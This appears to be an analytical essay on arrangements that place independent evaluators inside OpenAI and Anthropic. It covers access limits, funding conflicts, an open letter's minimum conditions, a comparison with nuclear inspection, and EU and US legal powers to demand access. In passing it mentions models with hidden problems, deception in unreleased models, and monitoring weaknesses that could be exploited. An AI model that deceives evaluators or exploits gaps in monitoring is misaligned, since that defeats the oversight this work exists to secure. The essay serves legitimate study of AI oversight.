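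In an announcement quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI gives METR access to its largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR can choose its own priorities within that run and test checkpoints, copies of the model saved along the way, for misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed. It also plans to test the monitors separately.

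Goodfire's researchers will examine the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. This role is less like an inspector's, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The work may still make the models safer, but it gives the public less assurance than a report written for outsiders.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the parties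 have not settled the details.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a large gap in public reporting. AI companies use some models in-house before releasing them, or without releasing them at all, and METR's report on the four companies was about the risks from this kind of use. If Transluce found serious deception in an unreleased model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive an unredacted report, but it could not tell the public. Although this protects OpenAI's product plans, it also means the committee has to act on its own.

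Apollo Research may not publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitor for two weeks, Apollo can report it only if it can see the gap in the logs or OpenAI confirms it. The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be mistaken or know only part of the story, but it also gives OpenAI control over the evidence that is most likely to exist only in people's memories. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

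OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is one of seven principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable when evaluators find a weakness in a monitoring system that someone could exploit. It makes less sense when they find that OpenAI's safety argument is wrong, because withholding that finding doesn't protect anyone.

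### Who pays the embedded evaluators

METR can afford to take no payment for its assessments because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Transluce and its staff take no money for the OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and temporary workspace.

Anthropic, by contrast, pays Accenture directly, and Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Spread evenly over five years, $1 billion is $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in those six months. A damaging report could put at risk both a large contract and Accenture's relationship with an important supplier. Its consultants may resist that pressure, but the arrangement has the weakness that the Gujarat experiment removed by paying auditors from a central fund.

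Anthropic does not dispute the principle. When it announced the deal, it said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet. A month later it wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that the firm as a whole may not depend on Anthropic, but the team doing the evaluations presumably would.

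An evaluator that refuses a company's money can still have other ties to it. Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, is socially close to the company and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

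The objection is strongest on authority, since Anthropic can end the arrangement. METR's record is somewhat reassuring on closeness, because METR has told readers that an Anthropic report did not support its own conclusion and has disclosed the company's heavy redactions. But friendly evaluators could still be lenient in ways nobody sees, such as not asking for a document. Few people understand frontier models, and many of them have worked with or near the companies, so a strict rule against social ties would exclude much of the available expertise.

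### The open letter and the critics

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask for five things that they say embedded evaluation would need to be credible.

- Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. A frontier AI company should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on their findings.
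- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact only for a limited time, to protect such things as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
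- The company should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such findings.
- Access should match that of the company's own highly privileged employees, with private conversations with relevant staff.

Accenture fails the first condition because, according to that day's news, it has other significant business with Anthropic. METR's terms at Anthropic come much closer, though they do not guarantee that Anthropic will keep the evaluators after a bad report. OpenAI does well to admit several organisations but does not give them enough access. Transluce's chief executive signed the letter, and two months later his organisation accepted terms that do not meet the letter's conditions. He may reasonably have judged that six weeks of limited access was better than none, and Transluce has been open about how its terms differ from the letter's.

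In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, was more critical. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the four can read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work.

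Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the four organisations are good choices and welcomes the programme, but says it does not fulfil Altman's promise. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. A current employee who knows of a problem might well hesitate to contact an evaluator if the company will hear about it first.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list and ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both sides can be right, because a checkpoint from OpenAI's largest training run is valuable evidence that outsiders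 could not normally get, but it does not show what engineers were worried about that week.

Apollo Research had warned of the same danger before it signed. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) argues that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

### Compared with nuclear inspection

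Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Nuclear inspection has to meet a harder standard, because it must work even when the host country may be hiding a weapons programme.

The first difference is who chooses the inspector. A state can object to an individual IAEA inspector, but it cannot hire a different agency. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, agreed terms with each and can decide whether to invite them back. Even a scrupulous evaluator has to think about its next agreement with the company, as METR acknowledges in its account of the four-company report.

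Evaluators who work inside a company should be able to check it without advance notice. If METR's team can open Anthropic's internal tools whenever it likes, staff cannot prepare for a particular day. The advantage is smaller at OpenAI, where evaluators must ask for anything outside the agreed scope and the company has time to consider the request. Staff at both companies also know that the evaluators are there, and could move a sensitive conversation to somewhere the evaluators cannot see.

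A greater weakness is that the evidence may be incomplete. An AI evaluator who sees only selected training runs can miss problems in the others, just as inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme. Suppose a company has made 20 training runs, two of which produced a model with a serious hidden problem. An evaluator who picks five at random has a 45 percent chance of including at least one of the two. If the company knows which runs have the problem and picks the five itself, it can leave both out.

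Choosing the largest run, as METR and OpenAI have done, is a sensible use of limited time because that run probably produced the most capable model, but it cannot show that the other runs were free of problems. Access to internal messages and unrestricted conversations with staff would help, since someone is likely to mention a run or an incident missing from the official list.

After a bad finding, the IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council, while an embedded evaluator can only publish the finding or take it to the company's board and leave any further action to others. Publication can have some effect. NPR reports that METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic led to calls for new regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI. But the effect depends on whether politicians and the press take an interest.

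The inspection calculation shows how the limits combine. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the evidence of a false safety claim falls within the evaluator's scope, a 60 percent chance that the evaluator then recognises it and an 80 percent chance that the finding survives redaction. The probability of public exposure is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the company does better by being honest only if its loss from exposure would be more than about three times its gain from the claim. If a wider scope raises the first chance to 90 percent, the probability of exposure rises to 0.43 and a loss of 1.3 times the gain is enough. Wider access can therefore compensate for a mild penalty, but not if the company can end the evaluation without consequence.

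### Public powers to demand access

A government can penalize refusal, though the United States has so far relied mostly on promises. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord sets a voluntary deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring one. OpenAI says its four agreements fulfill its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. A company can apparently meet the pledge without giving the auditor or evaluator anything like an employee's access.

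The EU has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and other information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the office is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code.

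The EU can fine a company that refuses access or supplies misleading information up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Voluntary evaluators have no such penalty to impose when a company refuses them access. Under the EU rules, a company also cannot choose a more lenient evaluator, because the AI Office decides whom to appoint.

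The powers have limits. The Act's duties mainly concern models companies put on the EU market, so a model a company uses only for its own research may fall outside them. An evaluation also starts with a formal request, whereas an embedded evaluator may come across something nobody thought to ask about. The office also needs people who can carry out evaluations. METR says it already gives the office technical assistance, so public and voluntary checks draw partly on the same experts.

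In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies permanently, with a legal right of access. The companies would have no say over who employs the evaluators, and the evaluators would not lose a contract over an unflattering report. They would still need the technical skill that private groups have built up, and protection from political pressure. The bill is only a discussion draft. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
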